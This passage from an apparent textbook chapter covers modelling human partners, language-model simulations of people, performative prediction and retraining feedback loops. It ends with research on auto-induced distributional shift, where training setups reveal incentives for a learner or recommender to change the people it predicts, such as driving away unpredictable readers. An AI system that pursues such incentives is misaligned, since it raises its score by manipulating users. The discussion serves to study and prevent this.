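Suppose a self-driving car has to merge into dense traffic, and its model predicts that 95% of drivers will make room if it merges firmly. The model was trained on records of human drivers interacting with each other, which contain mostly gentle merges. The true figure for firm merges is 85%. Drivers later learn that the car always backs off if they don't yield, and then only 60% make room. The prediction is now 35 points too high, with 10 points due to the model's original error and 25 due to drivers adapting. The car's search for the best action also tends to increase the model's original error, because it favors actions whose results the model overestimates. Extrapolation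 error causes a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning.

### Cooking with a cloned partner

Programs trained by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves, have beaten experts at Go without a model of people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why self-play works less well in cooperation. In their example of a competitive game, the program prepares for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program relies on its partner to make the best move and expects 8 points, but both get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

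They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, and serve the soup for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, divided the games into two sets, and used behavior cloning to train one model of a human player on each set. The AI began training with a copy of itself as its partner, which they gradually replaced with one of the two models. The other model stood in for a real person in simulated tests.

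In simulation, self-play agents scored very well with themselves, but when paired with the stand-in, they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one of three kinds of agent. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent or an agent trained with a varied population of programs. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the rest.

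The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapted. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even with someone standing in the way. People learned to move aside, but the model that stood in for them in simulation could not. Adaptation therefore helped most when the agent did little to accommodate its partner. The clone-trained agent could not learn to take advantage of a partner's adaptability, because its training partner never adapted.

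A small error in the model of a partner can greatly affect how well a planning program performs. One planner did well when it knew its partner's exact rule for choosing actions, but it got stuck in loops when it planned for one clone and played with the other, even though both clones came from the same kind of games in the same kitchen. The planner required clones that always made the same choice in the same situation, which may have made its plans more fragile.

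Training with an erratic partner might help even if that partner doesn't resemble people. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since training with a varied population of programs didn't help. They concede that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

Later work has followed that suggestion. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a method that automatically selects the layouts an agent trains on. Selecting them by the team's score, instead of by how far that score fell short of the best possible one, improved coordination in all five test layouts. But the partner in those tests was again a program standing in for a person. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes experiments with people and reports that agents coordinate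 better with them after learning social norms. Learning norms is promising because a convention about who gives way may carry over to new partners better than the habits of particular pairs.

### Searching for better moves near human play

A best response to a clone can exploit blunders that real people rarely make. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, reduced this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players in this version can't talk, but they still need one another's support to gain territory. The search gives each policy π a value that falls as it departs from human play:

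average Q of π's moves − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is a policy cloned from human games, Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the estimates Q are fixed, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose one move 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare move is worth 0.1 more on a scale where complete victory is 1. The policy plays the rare move 2.7% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time with λ = 0.01.

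The method simulates players with a range of λ values, so some follow the clone closely and others avoid its worst mistakes. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, usually chooses its own moves with a very small λ, which lets it prepare for human-like players without having to play like them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents against people. 62 people played 200 games, each with one agent and six people, so an average player would score about 14%. One of the other agents, BRBot, uses the plain two-step method of training a model to imitate people and then learning a best response to that model.

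| Agent | Training | Score against people | Score against a mix of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a looser limit for some players | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Best response to cloned people | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus's lead over BRBot in games against people could be chance, because each agent played only 50 such games and the standard errors are 3 to 4 points. The lead is clear in games against programs, where the standard errors are about 1 point. Human data evidently helped, since both methods that used it scored well above DORA.

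The players knew that each game included an AI but not which player it was. This made it hard for them to learn its habits, so the tournament is better evidence about the first bracket than about the second.

### Simulating people with language models

Language models are trained on text about people in far more situations than anyone could record in a game, so researchers also use them to simulate people. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had one language model set tax rates to raise the total welfare of up to 100 simulated workers. Each worker was a language model with a written biography and a skill level drawn from American census data. The workers adjusted their hours after each tax change. The tax-setting model reached 62% of the best possible welfare when workers had 8 steps to adjust to each change, and 90% when they had 128.

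Unlike the clones in Overcooked, these simulated workers respond to a new rule. But Karten and colleagues calculated the welfare figures from the simulated workers, which means they measure how well the planner responds to the model. The figures don't show whether real workers would change their hours the same way.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. About 1,000 people answered similar questions. The people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices.

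Part of the explanation is that changing the price also changed how the model filled in details the prompt hadn't mentioned. When asked for the price the shopper had paid last time, or for the price of a competing product, the model gave higher figures if the current price was higher. In real stores these prices do rise and fall together, but an experimenter who changes one price leaves the shopper's past and the other prices as they were.

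This is the same difference as in the braking example. If d is the price and y the purchase, the simulation tends toward P(y | d), while the experiment measures P(y | do(d)). Suppose shoppers buy a soda 80% of the time if it is cheaper than its rival and 20% of the time if it isn't. The soda costs $4 and the rival $5. Raising only the soda's price to $6 should cut purchases from 80% to 20%. But if the model treats $6 as a sign of an expensive store where the rival costs $7, it will predict no change.

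Stating more details in the prompt holds them constant but also draws attention to them. When Gui and Toubia specified a rival's price in a test of demand for Coca-Cola, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. In another test, adding personal characteristics to the prompt made predictions more accurate at first, but adding more made them less accurate.

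They recommend telling the model that the price was chosen at random, and from what range. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in purchase probability from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. Training on the survey answers helped much more. The error on types of product left out of training was 0.134 without the description of the experiment and 0.113 with it. When they added records of Amazon purchases to the training data, the error was 0.233 without the description and 0.120 with it, so the description also helped the model distinguish experimental data from ordinary data.

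Researchers usually hide an experiment's design from human subjects, who might otherwise try to give the desired answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, warn that language models may also recognize a test and answer differently. Gui and Toubia's prompt partly avoids this problem by asking the model to act as an expert and predict what a customer who doesn't know the design would do.

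### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Suppose 60% of people get vaccinated without a reminder and 65% with one. A simulation that predicts 62% in both cases is within 3 points each time but misses the reminder's entire effect. Someone choosing a policy needs to know that effect, so realistic answers are weak evidence that a simulation can help them choose.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 people in 62 countries to test how accurately language models predict individual answers and treatment effects. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their errors in the effects of the 11 treatments were about twice as large. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. Choosing the prompt that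 gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome.

GPT-4o mini predicted people's actions less accurately than their attitudes. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in the model's simulated answers. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, predicted attitudes generally moved in the right direction, while predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. The model apparently based its predictions of actions partly on the beliefs people would report.

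Training a model on past experiments can make its answers more realistic without settling this question. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which brought predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in unseen studies. That figure measures how closely the answers match under each condition, so it can improve without an equal improvement in the estimated effects.

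In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) checked this with two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Models trained only on a pilot (a fifth of the trial's participants) gave estimates between 1.6 and 2.8 points. But the effect measured in the pilot was itself 1.6 points, so the models had mostly copied it, including its chance error.

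These pilot-trained models' predictions for the five Swedish treatments were typically off by 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for always predicting no effect. Chance variation in the trial alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so even a trial with thousands of participants couldn't distinguish a model that had learned the effects from one that had learned nothing about them. The models did predict which Swedes would get vaccinated, but a regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well.

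Simulated participants may still save some money. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka propose combining a model's predictions with human data rather than substituting them for it. When Batistoni and colleagues did this in Sweden, precision improved by as much as it would have with up to about 250 extra participants. Researchers measure the predictions' errors on real participants and correct for them, so the method doesn't require the model to understand the treatment.

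### Known treatments and new ones

A model can forecast a published experiment well because the results were in its training data. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, but some of the correct predictions may have been remembered findings. Accuracy was lower on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

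In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. In a commentary on the published study, the economist Bickley notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation could still be high because correlation doesn't depend on scale, and predictions exactly twice the true effects would have a correlation of 1. Such forecasts can help rank messages, but they exaggerate how much the best message would achieve.

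The best recent evidence on new experiments comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which asked models to predict the effects directly instead of simulating participants. The models had no web access and saw only the plans that researchers had registered in advance. The results became public after the models' training data ended. Across 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

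Measured by squared error, which gives large misses more weight, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.021, against 0.035 for the average of other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The forecasts had nearly the right scale, unlike GPT-4's: the slope of the line relating reported effects to forecasts was 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

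These results are compatible with those from Sweden. Vivalt tested much newer models on many trials, and a model can use its training data about similar studies to forecast a result directly, even if it describes no individual correctly. For someone choosing among ordinary economic programs, such forecasts are already a better guide than the average of other studies.

A new trial can still test a familiar kind of treatment, such as a cash payment, so these results are weaker evidence about unprecedented rules. Vivalt's average also covers large differences between papers, a few of which accounted for much of the squared error. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models predicting behavior from task descriptions could fail badly under unfamiliar experimental conditions. The models sometimes reversed the true relationship, and standard validation did not detect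 the problem.

### Testing how people respond

Some common tests only check whether a simulation looks reasonable. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) used ten simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates to predict how COVID-19 rules affected people's movements. The system had a lower average error than a statistical model but did worse in three of six categories. To test it on other rules, the researchers checked that it predicted more people staying at home under stricter ones. The predicted share rose from 73% to 95%, but many wrong models would also predict an increase. Koaik and colleagues accept that this test shows plausibility, not causal effects.

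A stronger test has the model predict the change a treatment causes, compares that forecast with a prediction of no effect, and includes enough people to tell the two apart. The treatment should differ in kind from those in the training data, and the model should not have access to its results. Reversing a message, as Li and Ji did, is also a useful check, because a model that captures how people respond to the message should change its forecast to match.

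Forecasts that are right on average can still mislead someone who uses them to choose an action. Suppose a city simulates the effects of 100 messages, each of which would actually raise vaccination by 2 points, and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest forecast will average about 9.5 points, but the message chosen will raise vaccination by only 2. The decisive test is therefore an experiment that randomly assigns real people to the chosen action or an alternative.

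The trial also has to last long enough for people to adapt, and they must be able to tell what kind of agent they are dealing with. For a self-driving car, this could mean assigning whole towns to different driving policies and comparing the first weeks with the following year. Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting new data on how people behave with the current agent and refitting the human model. This would correct the model's errors in situations the agent creates, but each new model would describe people who had adapted to the previous agent.

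## Retraining on data the system has already influenced

Companies already retrain many predictive models on the newest data, much as Carroll and colleagues propose for models of human partners. If people respond to a model's predictions, each new version learns from data the previous version helped produce. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that estimates how likely loan applicants are to default. The bank charges applicants who seem risky more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default, which changes the outcomes in the bank's records. Applicants can also change the information the model uses, for example by adjusting how many credit lines they hold because they expect the model to count them.

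In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the distribution it is supposed to predict. The Lucas critique is about the same kind of response, but this section covers what happens when someone keeps refitting the model to the changed data.

### Stable models and optimal models

Write θ for the numbers that define a model, z for one record, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on that record. Machine learning usually assumes that the records come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of records that appear once model θ is in use. In the notation of interventions, D(θ) is the distribution of z under do(θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

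PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

Retraining takes the data from the current model, θₜ, and finds the model that fits them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an engineer can check whether a model is stable using only that model's data, but would have to know how people would respond to every other model to check whether it is optimal.

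The two can differ even in a very simple case, adapted here from one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples. Suppose that when a model gives an event the probability p, the event's true probability becomes

0.7 + 0.2 · (p − 0.5)

If the system predicts 0.75, the event happens 75% of the time, so the prediction is stable. If it predicts 0.833, the event happens 76.7% of the time, so the prediction is too high. Yet 0.833 is the optimal prediction, because the event becomes more certain and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A learner that accounts for its own influence can therefore reduce its error by changing people, whereas ordinary retraining treats each batch of data as given and stops at 0.75.

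### When retraining settles down

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and the average outcome is then 10 + 0.5θ. If the loss is squared error, retraining sets the next prediction to the average outcome:

θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5 · θₜ

Starting from 0, the predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. The final prediction is partly self-fulfilling, since the outcome would average only 10 if the model predicted 0. Records collected under the final model can't show this because they contain only outcomes around 20.

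If the coefficient is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions run 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 and keep growing. A stable prediction still exists at −20, but retraining from any other starting point moves the predictions further away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining converges. Their theorem has three conditions, each with its own number:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. It curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so each batch of data has a single best model.
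- The loss is β-smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the record or in the model.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. Changing the model by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift of the records that turns one distribution into the other.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

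εβ/γ

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the size of the coefficient. The factor is 0.5 in the case that converged and 1.5 in the one that didn't. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed that no better factor holds in general, because some problems converge exactly this slowly.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Without the upward curve, even a very weak response can cause endless swings. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ starts slightly above zero, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1, so retraining chooses that value. This makes y negative, so the next retraining chooses θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

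A sudden jump in people's response has a similar effect. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Such jumps are likely when an institution acts on a cutoff. If a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help.

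Predictions can also become wrong because people act on them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation app predicts that a small side road will be fastest, many drivers take it, and it becomes congested. Suppose the delay on the side road is 30 − 0.5θ minutes when the app predicts θ minutes, because a higher forecast keeps drivers away. If the first forecast is 0 and the app is retrained on each new delay, the next forecasts are 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75, which approach 20 from alternating sides. With a coefficient of −1.5 and a first forecast of 10, they are 15, 7.5, 18.75 and 1.9, which swing more and more widely around 12.

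The theorem depends only on the size of the response, so it applies equally to self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. But an engineer will notice a self-defeating error sooner, because a forecast of a 30-minute delay is followed by a delay of only 15 minutes. In the self-fulfilling example, a mistaken prediction of 30 looks only slightly wrong because it produces an average outcome of 25, although the outcome would have averaged 10 if the model had predicted 0.

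### Guarantees for stronger responses

One way to allow for stronger responses is to keep old data. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that retraining on the average of the last two batches converges for responses up to about 1.155 times the usual limit. They measure the response to a change in the model's predictions, not in its parameters. The gain can be larger in particular cases, such as the traffic example with a coefficient of −1.5, where averaging two batches makes the forecasts settle at 12. Averaging doesn't make them settle when the coefficient is +1.5, because it dampens swings but only slows growth in one direction.

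Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed all conditions on how people respond. They let the deployer keep every model it has trained and pick one at random each time. Their result uses regret, a standard measure from online learning. Regret is the total loss of T successive models, each on the data it produced, minus the loss of the best single model on all the same data. They proved that the random mixture is stable up to an error of

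Regret(T) / T

so the error vanishes if regret grows more slowly than T. With gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model in small steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and almost in proportion to 1/T for strongly convex ones. In the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, training on all past outcomes instead of the latest gives ½, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. The predictions gather around ½, and no fixed prediction would have done better on the pooled outcomes.

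Mixtures also avoid a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is above 1, and nobody knows a fast general method for PPAD-complete problems. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that earlier guarantees for a single policy need limits on people's response, while the guarantee for mixtures doesn't.

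The guarantee still requires a bounded loss and a training method with low regret. The paper's methods achieve low regret for convex losses over a bounded set of models, but the losses of large neural networks are not convex. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the model in the runaway example can predict at most 100. Retraining then settles at 100, where the outcome averages 160. No permitted prediction fits those outcomes better, so the model is stable even though its prediction is 60 too low on average.

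Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, ask how precisely a finite number of records determines each retrained model. Their confidence regions require ε < γ/β, some further conditions, and an estimate of how the data respond to the model. To get this estimate, they deploy slightly different versions of the model side by side, for example by setting different prices in different local markets. In the first numerical example, predicting 20 in some towns and 21 in others would give average outcomes of 20 and 20.5, which implies a coefficient of 0.5.

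A company usually tries a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues derived limits on how much worse the model can do on the full population than in the trial when people in both respond to it. In the worst case, the trial users' responses make the predictions come true and everyone else's make them fail, so the trial overstates how well the model will do. The limits depend on the number of people in the trial and the share of them who changed their behavior. A navigation company could measure that share by counting the drivers who switched routes. The limits hold for any response without sudden jumps.

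Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centers can use a model to predict who will remain unemployed for a long time and offer those people training. If the training works, they find jobs sooner, and the records no longer show what would have happened without it. As job centers send more people to training based on the model's predictions, the records show less about how people would otherwise have fared, and the guarantee about the model's accuracy in the rest of the country weakens.

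### Accurate predictions that do harm

Good accuracy after deployment doesn't show that a model has helped anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it treats only those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

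In this example, which uses invented numbers, the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

| | Before the model | With the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor | 60 of 100 survive, treated | 60 of 100 survive, treated |
| Fast-growing tumor | 40 of 100 survive, treated | 20 of 100 survive, untreated |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

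The last row shows the AUC, a common measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the probability that a random survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises even though twenty more patients die, because the two groups now differ more.

The model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived, so its predictions are no longer calibrated. An engineer who sees this will probably retrain it. The new model predicts 20% survival for these patients and 60% for the others. The hospital makes the same treatment decisions as before, and the next batch of data matches both predictions. The retrained model is performatively stable, meaning it is accurate on the data its own use produces, but using it still causes twenty avoidable deaths in every two hundred patients.

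Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look inaccurate. Suppose doctors give a cholesterol-lowering drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug brings their risk down to that of everyone else. The model's scores then no longer predict who will have a heart attack, and its AUC falls to 0.5. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would withdraw it, even though using it had prevented heart attacks.

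Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC after deployment means harm and when it means benefit. If doctors previously treated everyone, and now treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, a rise in AUC means harm and a fall means benefit. If they previously treated no one, the reverse is true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either doctors treat each group as they did before, or the treatment has no effect on the groups whose care changed.

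These results assume that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the rules are a poor substitute for measuring patients' outcomes. But in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some models harmed patients while their accuracy rose, sometimes by more than 0.1 in AUC. The researchers recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the model and comparing how their patients do. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

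A model's decisions can also remove the evidence that could correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Certain patients who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that level and stop receiving ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital's data won't show it, because no such patient gets the treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes the same problem in lending, where a bank that follows its model sees repayments only on the loans it approved.

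*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced. It also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. These patients are useful evidence, but they may have looked healthier to their doctors than they did in the records. The same confounding made the sepsis records hard to use.

Doctors face this problem even without AI. Most deaths after resuscitation from cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw life support from patients who seem unlikely to recover, so the signs that led to the decision will seem to have predicted the outcome correctly. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors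 did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of 29 tested patients who later did well had no reflexes in their pupils and corneas. But nobody with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

That is reassuring about the combined tests, but with only 33 good outcomes, the study could easily have missed an error rate of a few percent. It also left out patients whose life support had ended early. Those patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care, which makes a self-fulfilling prophecy less likely but doesn't rule it out.

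### Clicks, words and later training data

Researchers have measured some performative effects in the field. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how much a company can change people's behavior through its algorithm, and applies it to earlier data on search advertising. Moving an ad from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of about 21% over the average for the second position. The company's influence is at least this large, because the company can do more than swap two ads. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a randomized test of this kind, in which a browser extension changed the position of search results.

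An effect of this size matters for retraining. Suppose two ads are equally appealing, and a system ranks them by their past click rates. The ad that happens to start in first place gets about 28 clicks per 1,000 views, and the other gets about 23. A system that doesn't correct for position will rate the first ad higher and keep it in first place, and each new batch of data will support that ranking.

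Chatbots may be changing their future training data in a similar way, by influencing the words people use. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analyzed more than a million hours of recorded speech and found a measurable shift toward words that ChatGPT favors after its release in November 2022. The timing and the choice of words point to chatbots as the cause, but everyone gained access at once, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. The paper says the full causal effect is hard to measure.

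*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both abstracts and talks, though the effect on talks was only beginning to appear. Talks are weaker evidence than everyday conversation, because a speaker may repeat phrases from a paper or script that a chatbot helped to write.

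Developers can try to remove AI-written text from their training data, but these findings suggest that this wouldn't remove the influence of earlier models. Suppose people would normally use some word 10 times per million words. Each new model uses it five times as often as its training text does, perhaps because raters liked answers that contained it. People then move a tenth of the way from their normal rate toward the model's. If h is the rate in human text, the rate after the next model is

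0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 5h = 9 + 0.5h

Human use of the word starts at 10, rises to 14, 16 and 17, and approaches 18, even if every sentence in the training data comes from a person. If people moved a quarter of the way instead, the coefficient would be 1.25, and the word would keep spreading until something else stopped it. The studies of speech and writing show that people respond, but they don't measure this coefficient, so we can't use them to determine which case is closer to the truth.

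The later text is the right data for predicting how people write now, because readers and writers have changed. It is less useful for learning how people would write or speak without chatbots. Text from before November 2022 is free of ChatGPT's influence, but it contains nothing about events since then, and nobody can produce more of it.

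## When changing people improves the system's score

A model can sometimes lower its error by making predictions that change the people it predicts, but ordinary retraining never finds such predictions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked which training methods do find them in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

Auto-induced distribution shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. Suppose a news site scores its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can rise because the recommender gets better at predicting readers, or because readers get easier to predict as their interests narrow or people with unusual tastes leave. The site's owner presumably wants only the first kind of improvement, but both raise the score.

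Such a shift can also be desirable. A collision alarm is meant to prevent crashes, and it makes its own predictions false when drivers respond by braking in time.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behavior would raise the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

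On the news site, there is an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. A method that scores each prediction only on the click that follows hides this incentive, because it doesn't count a reader's departure the next week. A method that compares whole recommenders after a month can reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, because learning which articles drive people away could be too hard.

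A recommender can narrow people's interests as a side effect of showing them what they like, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Training rewards this narrowing only if causing it raises the score that training optimizes.

### A prediction test with a profitable wrong answer

Krueger and colleagues tested which methods reveal the incentive by building problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the first problem, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the learner is meant to predict zero for each. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ is exactly zero.

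Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. The average loss per step, adding the two errors, is

always predicting 0 and 0: 1 + 1 = 2

always predicting 0 and 0.51: 0 + (1 + 0.51²) ≈ 1.26

The wrong answer is better in the long run, so there is an incentive to give it, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't lead the learner to do so. The current variance of y₁ depends on the previous prediction, which the learner can no longer change. The loss on y₂ averages 1 plus the square of the current prediction, so each update pushes that prediction toward zero without accounting for its effect on the variance of the next y₁.

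Population-based training adds an outer loop. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the problem, and at regular intervals replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Random noise will occasionally push one learner's prediction for y₂ above 0.5. That learner's average loss soon falls from 2 to about 1.26, so the outer loop copies it.

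The outer loop reveals the incentive because a learner's score at the end of an interval includes the effects of its earlier predictions. In the experiments, with the task and loss function unchanged, large populations trained this way often predicted well above zero for y₂. Larger populations contain more lucky outliers, and shorter intervals allow more chances to copy them.

### Playing against one's past self

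The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is the agent itself one step earlier. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so the intended behavior is to defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the training method has revealed an incentive the designers meant to hide.

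Agents without an outer loop defected, but large populations with one often cooperated, even when selection took place after every step. The longer time scale therefore can't fully explain the cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, which raises its score. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, less than the steady cooperators. With a different outer loop, which maximized the total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only when the intervals were longer than one step.

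Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. The experimenters had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, and without them the agent always learned to defect.

The mechanism is the same as in the braking example. The agent cooperates mostly during stretches of cooperation, when it earns about 0, and defects mostly during stretches of defection, when it earns about −0.5. When its rewards are averaged over both, cooperating can look as good as defecting, even though defecting earns more in each row of the table. The previous action is a confounder, and setting the agent to ignore future rewards doesn't remove the confounding.

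### A simulated news site

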